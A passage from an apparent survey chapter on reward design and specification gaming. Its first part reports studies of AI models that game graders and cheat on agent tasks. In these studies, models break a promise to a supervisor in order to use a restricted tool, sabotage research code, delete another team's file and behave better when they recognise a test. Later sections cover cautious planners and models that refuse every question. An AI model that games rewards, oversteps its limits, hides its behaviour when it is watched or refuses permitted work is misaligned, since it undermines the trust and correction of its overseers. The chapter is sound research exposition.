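The crystal generator found its exploits by trial and error. A language model can also reason about what graders reward, drawing on text about graders in its training data. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

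Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, OpenAI's account of the work, points out that a model can skip difficult tests out of narrow habit, without considering the grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well if it believes good behaviour earns reward. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish such a model from one that pursues the intended aim.

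To separate the two, the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented articles and papers in which the grader prefers a programming style *f* and users prefer the opposite style. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

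where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often a copy uses style *f*. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. As a check, the researchers trained three models to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method identified the favoured party each time.

They then tested successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while gaps between other pairs of authorities changed little.

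In a second experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its task only by using it. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9 percent after reading that it rewards honesty. For an early version the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

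Højmark and colleagues did not run this experiment on a released model, and safety training might reduce the effect. They expect it may not, because a model that correctly predicts the grader earns full reward during safety training too. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early version keep its promise more often, probably by drawing attention to honesty.

### How often current models cheat

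In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The table gives the percentage of runs in which a model cheated. The Claude and Grok figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

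| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8 |

The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Google DeepMind's two Gemini 4 models also cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, though age may not be the only difference between them. Gray Swan's measure of cheating includes more than tricks that fool a scorer. For example, in one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

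Tests from the summer of 2026 gave much worse results. The UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models on 23 such tasks and found cheating in 37.1 percent of the passes, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. The average pass rate was 41.5 percent, but only 26.1 percent of attempts passed without cheating. Strict instructions against cheating lowered its overall rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more under some of the instructions.

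These figures don't form a trend, because the rate depends so much on the task. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which covers 13 older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated and the highest rate was 13.9 percent. The task's wording also affects the rate. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used a chess program in all 20 games meant to test its own ability, but in none of five games once the task defined "own ability".

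How often an agent cheats also depends on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When the instructions promised to accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33 percent of agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work, and 94 percent did after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent cheated. A low cheating rate for one agent working alone may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in a team.

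A low rate can also depend on the model recognising that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls these results tentative, and they come from a single task, but they are a reason not to assume that Gray Swan's rates apply in ordinary use. They also bear on the question, raised in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, of whether models are becoming aligned or just better at doing what they believe the grader rewards.

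### When a learned cheat spreads to other behaviour

Cheating on tests matters more because it can lead to other misbehavior. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks from real training runs. The model could pass every task by cheating. The researchers first gave it information about the available cheats, and in their main runs they kept mostly tasks that were hard to solve honestly. After the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more on tests unrelated to coding rewards, and it sometimes tried to sabotage research code.

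The set-up made cheating unusually easy to learn, so the experiment shows what reward hacking can lead to, but not how often. Designers can tell the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that works by narrowing the difference between what the designers ask for and what the reward reinforces.

Other experiments found a similar spread without reinforcement learning. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found that training on examples of low-harm cheating also led to cheating on tasks where this required serious harm and evading oversight. The effect varies between models. EleutherAI found that OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models carried cheating over to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. Training to cheat can also strengthen reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues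 measured a gap of 86 percentage points in the grader's favour in a GPT-OSS model that other researchers had trained to reward-hack, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a similarly trained Kimi K2.5 model.

### Penalties for detected gaming

If designers can detect a cheat, they can subtract points for it, which adds one more component to the reward. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried this on medical exam questions. They asked the model to reason in one marked section and answer in another, and wanted to stop it from giving an answer without reasoning or putting its reasoning in the wrong place. Their reward is

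$$R = R_{\text{answer}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{early}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{format}}$$

In the required format, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. A wrong answer in the wrong format earns −1, and the published formula does not specify a score for a right answer in the wrong format. The term $P_{\text{early}}$ measures how closely the reasoning section resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and applies only when the resemblance exceeds a threshold. $P_{\text{format}}$ is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning section.

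If the reasoning section has a similarity score of 0.8, the model receives a 0.4-point penalty whether or not its answer is right. In the required format, skipping the reasoning therefore increases the model's expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 40 percentage points.

Tarek and Beheshti trained two small models on 1,000 exam questions and tested them on 200 from the same exam and 200 from a broader set of health questions. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of responses with a detected violation, both in percent.

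| Model | Training | Same exam | Broader questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | None | 41 / 3 | 18 / 30 |
| Llama 3.2 | Without penalties | 41 / 11 | 20 / 32 |
| Llama 3.2 | With penalties | 42 / 6 | 15 / 36 |
| Qwen2.5 | None | 10 / 60 | 12 / 57 |
| Qwen2.5 | Without penalties | 34 / 23 | 19 / 45 |
| Qwen2.5 | With penalties | 40 / 5 | 19 / 20 |

The penalties clearly reduced violations for Qwen. For Llama, the rate on the same exam fell from 11 to 6 percent but stayed above the untrained model's 3 percent. On the broader questions, the Llama model trained with penalties did worst on both measures.

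The violation rate also comes from the same detectors that set the penalties, so a lower rate doesn't show that the reasoning improved. In a separate comparison, the overall rate fell from 13 to 2 percent, almost entirely because the model wrote less text before the reasoning section. Fifteen people preferred the penalised Llama model's responses more than five times as often as the untrained model's, but they did not compare them with responses from the model trained without penalties. Two AI judges graded 50 questions, and their scores for reward hacking were not positively correlated.

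The crystal generator's guard also penalizes gaming, and it worked much better. A program can count the elements in a structure without error, but resemblance to a stock phrase is a poor measure of whether a model has reasoned. After adding the guard, Prakash and colleagues watched for a shift to other poorly documented compounds, but no family of these grew large enough to trigger their alert.

Most detectors of cheating are less exact. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising what such detectors catch can teach a model to cheat in ways they miss. Their alternative, GRAFT, does not change the reward. When a monitor flags a response, training changes only a separate set of parameters, which the developers remove afterwards. In their experiments this prevented cheating, including some that the monitor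 could not detect, and the model still learned the intended task. They have tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

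## Constraints, shaping terms and rewards treated as evidence

A penalty for detected cheating is one more term in a weighted sum, and the designer still has to choose its weight. Several designs avoid that choice. In some, the designer instead supplies a limit, an order of priority or a measure of progress. In others, training treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted.

### Limits and multipliers

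A constraint asks the designer for a limit *d* on average cost, such as a monthly budget, instead of a weight. Training usually handles the limit through a Lagrangian:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{w \ge 0} \; J(\pi) - w\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

For any fixed *w*, the policy faces the familiar reward *q* − *wc* plus a constant. The difference is that training also adjusts *w*, which in this setting has the name Lagrange multiplier. After each policy update,

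$$w \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; w + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

where η is a step size. The weight rises while the policy overspends and falls while it underspends.

The three levels of effort are again guessing (quality 0.50, cost 0.1), medium effort (0.65, 0.5) and full effort (0.90, 1.0). Suppose the limit is 0.5, η is 0.4, and training finds the best policy for each *w* before *w* changes.

| Step | *w* | Best policy | Cost minus limit | Next *w* |
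|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | Full | +0.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | Full | +0.5 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.40 | Full | +0.5 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.60 | Guess | −0.4 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.44 | Full | +0.5 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.64 | Guess | −0.4 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.48 | Guess | −0.4 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.32 | Full | +0.5 | 0.52 |

The weight never settles. From step 4 onwards it repeats a nine-step cycle in which the policy chooses full effort in four steps and guesses in five. The average cost over the cycle is exactly the limit of 0.5, but full effort has twice that cost and guessing a fifth of it, so the designers' final policy depends on the step at which training stops. A smaller η narrows the swings in *w*, but the policy still jumps between full effort and guessing at *w* = 4/9. Medium effort, which meets the limit exactly, never appears because the policy still maximises a weighted sum at every step.

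Some limits cannot be met. Even guessing exceeds a limit of 0.05 by 0.05, so *w* grows by 0.02 at every step indefinitely, and quality eventually counts for almost nothing. If the system may also decline questions, it can meet the limit, but at best it can guess on half of them and decline the rest. Even a limit that can be met in principle can stop an untrained policy from learning, as happened with the simulated hand that Mani and colleagues trained to turn a pen.

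### An early test on composite reward models

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used limits to keep each component of a reward from being optimised past the point where it was a useful proxy. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One component compared the words of each reply with those of a reference reply. The other checked whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other automatic text measures stood in for human judgement.

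When the researchers trained on either component alone, this stand-in score rose and then fell. They call the component's value at the peak its proxy point. Because the two components were correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two proxy points, and they had to fit a surface to the results of several runs to find that pair.

Moskovitz and colleagues then trained the model to stay as close as possible to its original behaviour while holding each component at its proxy point. The multipliers in this version can turn negative, which pushes a component back down when it overshoots. This version did best over five runs, slightly ahead of one that only required each component to reach its proxy point, and both beat a tuned weighted sum. Thresholds 10 percent too high or too low gave worse results. A third version, which maximised the weighted sum while keeping each component below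 its proxy point, did less well, which they attributed to unstable optimisation.

This method requires more of the designer than setting a budget does, because finding the proxy points takes at least occasional access to the true objective. This is true even of a later variant that searched for them within a single run. The multipliers were also noisy, so the researchers confined them to a fixed range. The theory guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies over training, the same limitation as in the nine-step cycle above. The experiment covered one dataset and two components, with no human ratings.

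### Token budgets

More recent work applies multipliers to the length of reasoning. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set a budget of *B* tokens for the average response. The textbook method would charge each response *w*(*L* − *B*)/*B*, which pays a bonus for every token below the budget. In their test, this drove the model to extremely short, degenerate outputs early in training. LACONIC clips the charge at zero:

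$$R = q - w\,\max\left(\frac{L-B}{B},\, 0\right)$$

Shortening a response that is already within the budget therefore doesn't increase its reward. The multiplier *w* still depends on the average length of the whole batch. Once that average stays below *B*, *w* falls to zero and training continues on correctness alone.

LACONIC also caps the multiplier at $B/(L_{\max} - B)$, where $L_{\max}$ is the longest response allowed. Below this cap, a right answer of any length earns more than a wrong answer within the budget. The cap also stops *w* from growing indefinitely when the policy can't meet the budget, but it means the policy may stay over budget.

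The table compares a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after training. Accuracy is in percent. The average covers four mathematics benchmarks, of which AIME 2024 is the hardest for long answers.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 5,176 | 38.8 | 8,140 |
| GRPO, no budget | 48.4 | 3,484 | 29.6 | 6,122 |
| Budget 2,000 | 50.3 | 2,462 | 34.8 | 3,976 |
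| Budget 1,750 | 49.1 | 2,410 | 31.2 | 3,803 |
| Budget 1,500 | 48.3 | 2,119 | 29.6 | 3,458 |
| Budget 1,000 | 47.1 | 1,643 | 28.1 | 2,665 |

With a budget of 2,000, the model lost less than one point of average accuracy and used about half as many tokens. With a budget of 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 points on AIME but only 1.9 on MATH, an easier set. An average budget is meant to leave room for long answers to hard problems, but the clipped penalty counts against each long answer and gives no credit for the short ones that offset it. The constraint isn't the only possible cause of the AIME loss, because the run without a budget also lost nine points there. Every run stopped responses at about 4,000 tokens during training, which acts as a truncation penalty.

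On these tests the model exceeded three of the four budgets by at least a third, and the fourth by nearly a quarter. The tests allowed responses of up to 32,000 tokens and drew on different questions, and a limit on an average applies only to the questions included in it. Liu and colleagues also prove that clipping lowers expected reward by at most $B/L_{\max}$. With a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000, that bound allows a loss of half a point per question, so the theorem does little to guarantee the good results seen in the experiments.

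*Leash* (2025) combines a multiplier with a similar one-sided penalty and reports about 60 percent fewer tokens with accuracy preserved. Li and colleagues' multiplier method collapsed to nine-token guesses, but their constraint required a minimum share of short answers, whereas a one-sided penalty does not penalize an answer already within budget.

*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) swaps the objective and the constraint, minimizing length while keeping performance above a floor. The designer sets an acceptable accuracy instead of a token count. The length budget shrinks only while the model meets the floor, so too high a floor should leave answers long, which wastes money but does not teach the model to guess.

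### Ranking the objectives

Designers who can't set a weight or a limit for each objective may still be able to rank the objectives. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe algorithms that maximise the first reward, then maximise the second among the policies that are best on the first, and so on down the list. They prove that the algorithms converge to such policies, and use the algorithms to put safety ahead of performance.

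The designer supplies only the order of the objectives, and that order can be too strict. With quality first and cost second, the system makes a full effort on every question, even if full effort is right 90 percent of the time and a guess is right 89.9 percent of the time. With cost first, it declines every question. The second objective matters only when options tie on the first, and exact ties almost never happen with learned estimates of quality.

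It helps if the designer sets a tolerance, for example by treating two options as tied when their expected quality differs by no more than 0.06. On the easy questions in the three-effort example, where a guess is right 90 percent of the time and full effort 95 percent, the system then guesses. On the hard questions, where the figures are 10 and 85 percent, it does the work instead of guessing. That is a sensible division, but someone must choose the tolerance, which brings back part of the problem of choosing a weight.

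A gate and a lexicographic order both put one component first, but a gate ranks single responses and a lexicographic order ranks whole policies. If a gate gives 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a long correct answer and 1 for a short correct one, a policy whose short answers are right 60 percent of the time averages 0.6. A policy whose long answers are right 90 percent of the time averages only 0.45, but a lexicographic order with correctness first would choose it.

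### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Shaping rewards help an agent learn a long task, but the agent may keep collecting them and never finish. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer supplies a potential Φ(*s*), a number for each situation that estimates how far the agent has come. Whenever the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, training adds

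$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. Progress earns points, and going back loses them.

Consider a loop through places A, B and C with potentials 0, 5 and 10, and let γ be 0.9. The moves from A to B, B to C and C to A earn 4.5, 4 and −10. Discounted to the start of the lap, the total is

$$4.5 + 0.9 \times 4 - 0.81 \times 10 = 0$$

A bonus of 5 for each forward move, with no penalty for moving back, would instead give the agent 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 per lap. The agent could then circle forever, as the boat in CoastRunners did.

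The same cancellation happens on any path. Over *T* steps, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

As the attempt goes on, the first term shrinks towards zero. This leaves −Φ($s_0$), which the agent cannot influence, so the ranking of policies does not change. A lap that starts from B loses 1.36, but the shaping penalty on everything after the lap is smaller by the same amount. Shaping of this kind would also have removed the incentive for Popov and colleagues' robot arm to keep holding its brick. If the potential of holding the brick is 1 and γ is 0.99, the arm is rewarded once for the grasp and loses 0.01 for each further step of holding.

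The guarantee fails when an attempt ends in a situation whose potential isn't zero, because the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ then remains in the total. A car that crashes close to its destination would keep most of the points for getting there. Setting the potential to zero at every ending removes those points. The guarantee also fails if the designer leaves γ out of the shaping formula while training still discounts rewards. In the loop above, the bonuses would then be 5, 5 and −10, and each lap would earn 5 + 4.5 − 8.1 = 1.4 points after discounting.

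Even when its conditions hold, the guarantee for potential-based shaping covers only the best policy, and a misleading potential may lead training that stops earlier to a different policy. This kind of shaping also cannot repair a reward that favours the wrong policy or add a preference for low cost, since both would require changing which policy is best. It can benefit only agents that act over several steps. It has no effect on a language model that earns one reward for a whole response, because the attempt ends after a single action. Every response to a prompt therefore receives the same −Φ($s_0$), which GRPO removes by subtracting the group's mean.

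### Putting components on one scale

Normalising each component separately prevents differences in scale from determining how much each one influences training. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved that when components are uncorrelated under ordinary GRPO, the correlation between a component and the advantage equals that component's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two such components have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's is 5.1 and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has little effect on training. After separate normalisation, both correlations are 0.71. Multiplying a component by a positive number or adding a constant to it then leaves the advantage unchanged, so designers can combine existing scores without first converting them to a common scale.

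They tested this on translation from English into easy-to-read Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One of its translations was an English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability. The table shows both training scores for this model and how often an AI judge preferred its output to the untrained model's.

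| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred by judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0 |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6 |
| Separate normalisation | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8 |

A Qwen model trained with separate normalisation did even better with the judge, at 88.8 percent, although neither of its training scores moved by more than 0.01. Balanced components can't fully explain that gain.

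Even with separate normalisation, the designer still has to supply weights if some components matter more than others, and this remains a large problem. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia used their method, GDPO, to train DeepSeek models to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both GRPO and GDPO maximised the length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered under GDPO but declined under GRPO after step 400. On AIME, the model scored 29.8 percent before training, 23.1 percent after GRPO and 29.4 percent after GDPO.

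Lowering the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME answers over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. Giving the length reward only when the answer was right worked better. It raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Separate normalisation therefore corrects for differences in scale but not in difficulty, which fits its collapse in Li and colleagues' brevity experiments.

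GDPO's tests also complicate the case for Dr. GRPO, which keeps the designer's weights by leaving out the division. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained to call tools, with scores for correctness (−3 to 3) and format (0 or 1). Without the division, none of its calls had the right format in the final evaluation. With ordinary GRPO, 76.3 percent did, and with GDPO, 80.7 percent, averaged over five runs.

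### Reading the written reward as evidence

All these designs take the components as given and change how training combines them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) also questions the components. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works there, so the reward is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations but poor evidence of what they want in others.

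To use this evidence, the designer supplies the written reward $\tilde r$, the environment in which it was meant to work, and a set of rewards that might express the true objective, with a prior probability *P*(*r*) for each. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy that the written reward produces in that environment, and let $J_r(\tilde\pi)$ be its return if *r* is the true reward. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(r \mid \tilde r) \;\propto\; P(r)\,\frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\,J_r(\tilde\pi)\bigr)}{Z(r)}$$

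β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. *Z*(*r*) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, so a candidate gains support only if the written reward suits it better than the alternatives would.

Suppose a designer penalises grass, and the robot must infer whether grass matters. In the training environment, the penalty makes the robot take a detour worth 8 points. Without it, the robot would cross the grass, which is worth 9 points if grass is harmless and 5 if it isn't. With β = 1, a designer who cares about grass would write the penalty with probability $e^8/(e^8+e^5)$, or 95 percent, and one who doesn't would write it with probability 27 percent. Starting from even odds, the robot should assign a probability of 78 percent to grass mattering.

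The training environment had no lava, so every candidate value for lava fits the written reward equally well and the probabilities stay at their priors. If lava later appears in the robot's path, a robot that follows the written reward literally gives lava no penalty and drives through it, while the Bayesian robot remains uncertain about lava's value.

Knowing that a reward is uncertain helps only if the planner uses that uncertainty. Suppose crossing one square of lava saves 4 points of travel, and lava might be worth −10, 0 or 10 points with equal probability. The average is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward still crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst-case reward. Crossing could lose 6 points, so the robot goes around.

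The tests used simulated worlds with no lava in training and 5 percent lava afterwards. Robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they received only 50 measurements per square and no label for lava. The advantage was smaller when the designer defined the reward through a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, and the robot headed for a target that both recognised.

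The method assumes, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) restates, that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Many failures of composite rewards violate this assumption. If a policy learns to write nine-token guesses during training, the method would treat those guesses as evidence of what the designer wanted. The method also needs the true reward to be among the candidates, and it solves a planning problem for each alternative reward, which limits it to small worlds.

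*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) eases the designer's task by letting them write a separate reward for each training environment. The method combines these rewards as independent evidence about one true objective. It then maximises expected reward, so it lacks the worst-case caution that kept the robot out of the lava.

### When caution becomes inaction

Worst-case planning avoids anything unfamiliar, harmful or not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

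The planner's caution depends on what it compares each route with. If every candidate reward gives the starting position a value of zero, a robot that is very unsure about the alternatives stays where it is. Comparing routes with typical behaviour in training worked best in the tests, probably because the new maps still offered familiar routes. This baseline would be less useful in a world with few familiar options.

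The same thing can happen to a system that answers questions. Suppose it doesn't know whether the penalty λ for a wrong answer should be 0 or 9 points. If it plans for the worst, it applies Chow's threshold for λ = 9 and answers only when it is more than 90 percent sure. If it is rarely that sure, it declines almost everything. Che and colleagues propose that the system report its confidence, which would let an operator who may know how bad a wrong answer would be make the decision instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

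### Repairing a reward with preferences

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues base a training method on such questions. The designer supplies a proxy reward, a reference policy and judgements about which of two attempts is better. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, compares its attempts with the reference policy's, and fits a correction *g* to the judgements. The next round trains on the original proxy plus *g*. Because the comparisons come from the trained policy's behaviour, they can expose gaming that appears during training and that inverse reward design would miss.

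Let $R(\tau)$ be the corrected return of an attempt τ. The method assumes that a judge prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\bigl(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)\bigr)$$

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose the traffic proxy gives 10 points to an attempt that blocks the on-ramp and 6 to ordinary driving, and the judge prefers ordinary driving. The proxy gave that judgement a probability of only 2 percent. Lowering the first return by 8 points would raise the probability to 98 percent, but so would raising the second by 8.

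Two extra terms in the loss determine where the correction, *g*, changes the reward. One keeps *g* near zero on pairs the original proxy already ranked correctly. The other keeps it near zero on the preferred attempt in pairs the proxy ranked wrongly, so *g* mainly changes the reward for the behaviour the judge rejected. Both terms fade over successive rounds in case the proxy has other kinds of error. Without them, training was less stable because the correction started to reward poor actions by the reference policy.

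The researchers tested the method on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato-watering simulations, with three runs of each. They scaled the results so that the reference policy scored 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scored 1. Policies trained on the repaired rewards scored above 0 in all four simulations. After two corrections, the method scored well above every alternative except in traffic, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative, including the penalties from Laidlaw and colleagues that keep a policy near the reference, in all four simulations. It still worked with a randomly initialised reference policy, which suggests that the reference only needs to provide a contrast.

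A program, rather than a person, judged these attempts, generating preferences from the true reward with some random noise. Human judgements would be harder to obtain, since the method compares whole attempts and each one in the glucose simulation lasts 5,760 steps. The two theoretical guarantees also don't fully cover the experiments. One applies to a variant with extra exploration that the researchers did not run. The other is that the policy will be at least as good as the reference once training stops changing it, but this requires judgements without noise.

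A repaired reward is still a proxy. When the researchers trained new policies on the final rewards for longer than before, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations but eventually got worse in the glucose simulation.

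## Telling gaming from an intended trade-off

A router trained on *q* − *wc* may end up sending every question to the cheap model. That looks like gaming, but it can happen for three reasons:

- Misstated reward: the policy scores well, but the reward doesn't express what the designers want. Only this is specification gaming.
- Training failure: another policy would earn more under the same reward, but training did not find it. The models that Che and colleagues trained to refuse every question are an example.
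- Intended trade-off: the policy is the best one under the reward, and the reward states the designers' preferences correctly. Always choosing a strong model for multi-step tasks may be an example, because Li and colleagues found that such models often finish in far fewer steps than weaker but faster ones.

The formal definition of a hackable reward doesn't distinguish these cases, because it compares possible policies and doesn't assess the one that training produces.

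The remedy depends on the cause. Designers have to rewrite a misstated reward, and more training on it may make matters worse. If the agent exploits a bug in its environment, *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recommends repairing the environment, though it calls the boundary between a misstated reward and a bug fuzzy. If training failed, designers should keep the reward and improve the algorithm, starting policy or training data. An intended trade-off needs no repair, and the designers could drop the router and call the cheap model directly.

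### Computing the best policy

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) gives an example small enough to check exactly. An agent moves around a grid of 25 squares and loses 0.1 points for most steps. The goal is eight steps away and worth 10 points. A pit four steps away ends the attempt and normally carries a 10-point penalty, but Jueng turned this penalty into a reward. Whether the pit was worth 5 points or 20, the agent learned to enter it in all ten training runs.

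A program can compute the best policy for a grid this small. With rewards discounted by 5 percent per step, walking to the goal is worth 6.38 points. Entering a pit with a 5-point reward is worth only about 4.0, so the agents that did this had missed a better policy. The pit was closer, and falling into it ended each attempt before they could find the goal. Jueng at first mistook this case for reward hacking. When the pit's reward is 20 points, entering it is worth 16.86 and is the best policy. Entering the pit becomes better than walking to the goal when its reward exceeds 7.77 points.

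The calculation can identify a training failure, but it can't distinguish a misstated reward from an intended trade-off. If the designer gave the pit 20 points by mistake, the agent is gaming the reward, but if the square is a charging station that the agent should visit, it is doing what the designer wanted. Designers can determine which is the case by ranking some possible outcomes themselves, preferably before they see the trained policy.

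### Comparing the policy with simple rules

Most tasks are too large to solve exactly, but constant and random policies are easy to score. If one of them earns more reward than the trained policy, training has failed, even if the reward is also flawed. If the trained policy only matches the best constant policy, it may not have learned to respond usefully to individual inputs, or responding to them may not increase the reward.

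Li and colleagues' router benchmark includes such baselines. On one of its measures, a router earns 1 point for choosing the fastest model that answers correctly, less for a slower correct one and nothing for a wrong answer. Always choosing the smallest model, regardless of the question, scored 0.29. The best router trained on complete logs scored 0.44, but the best one trained on logs with only one model's answer per question scored 0.27, below the baseline. This suggests that the incomplete training data caused the low scores.

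In other comparisons the constant rule is the best choice. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) compared four open-source routers with fixed choices at different dollar values for quality. In its main comparison a fixed choice always came first. The best choice was the cheapest tier of models when quality had a low dollar value, the middle tier from about $0.46 and the strongest tier from about $3.29. When the comparison covered only live runs and included the router's fee, one router led above $8.90, so the result also depends on which costs and tasks the designers count.

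Designers should run the same check on their held-out measure of quality. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38 percent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In some of these tasks, the correct response is to refuse a request and leave the database unchanged. *Avalon-M1* (2026) recommends testing automatically that every stub, such as an empty output or a constant answer, scores about zero. It also describes a scoring scheme that gave no credit for a constant verdict but a quarter of the credit for a coin flip, which is a reason to test random policies too.

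### Varying the payoff and the starting point

Retraining a policy with different weights on one reward term shows the weight at which its behaviour switches. If the switch happens near the weight calculated from the reward, the reward probably explains the behaviour. If it happens far from that weight, or never happens, training is more likely to be the cause.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested such a prediction. They trained language models to judge, for example, whether a program has a bug. The reward paid *b* for the verdict "correct", which the grader did not check, and *r* for the verdict "buggy" if the model also supplied an input on which the program failed. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays. If the model's attempts to prove a bug succeed with probability *p*, honesty pays better when

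$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

In a similar task about logical deductions, all three runs at a ratio of 0.80 collapsed into bluffing, while all four at 0.95 ended with 68 to 85 percent honest verdicts. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed in any of the seven settings.

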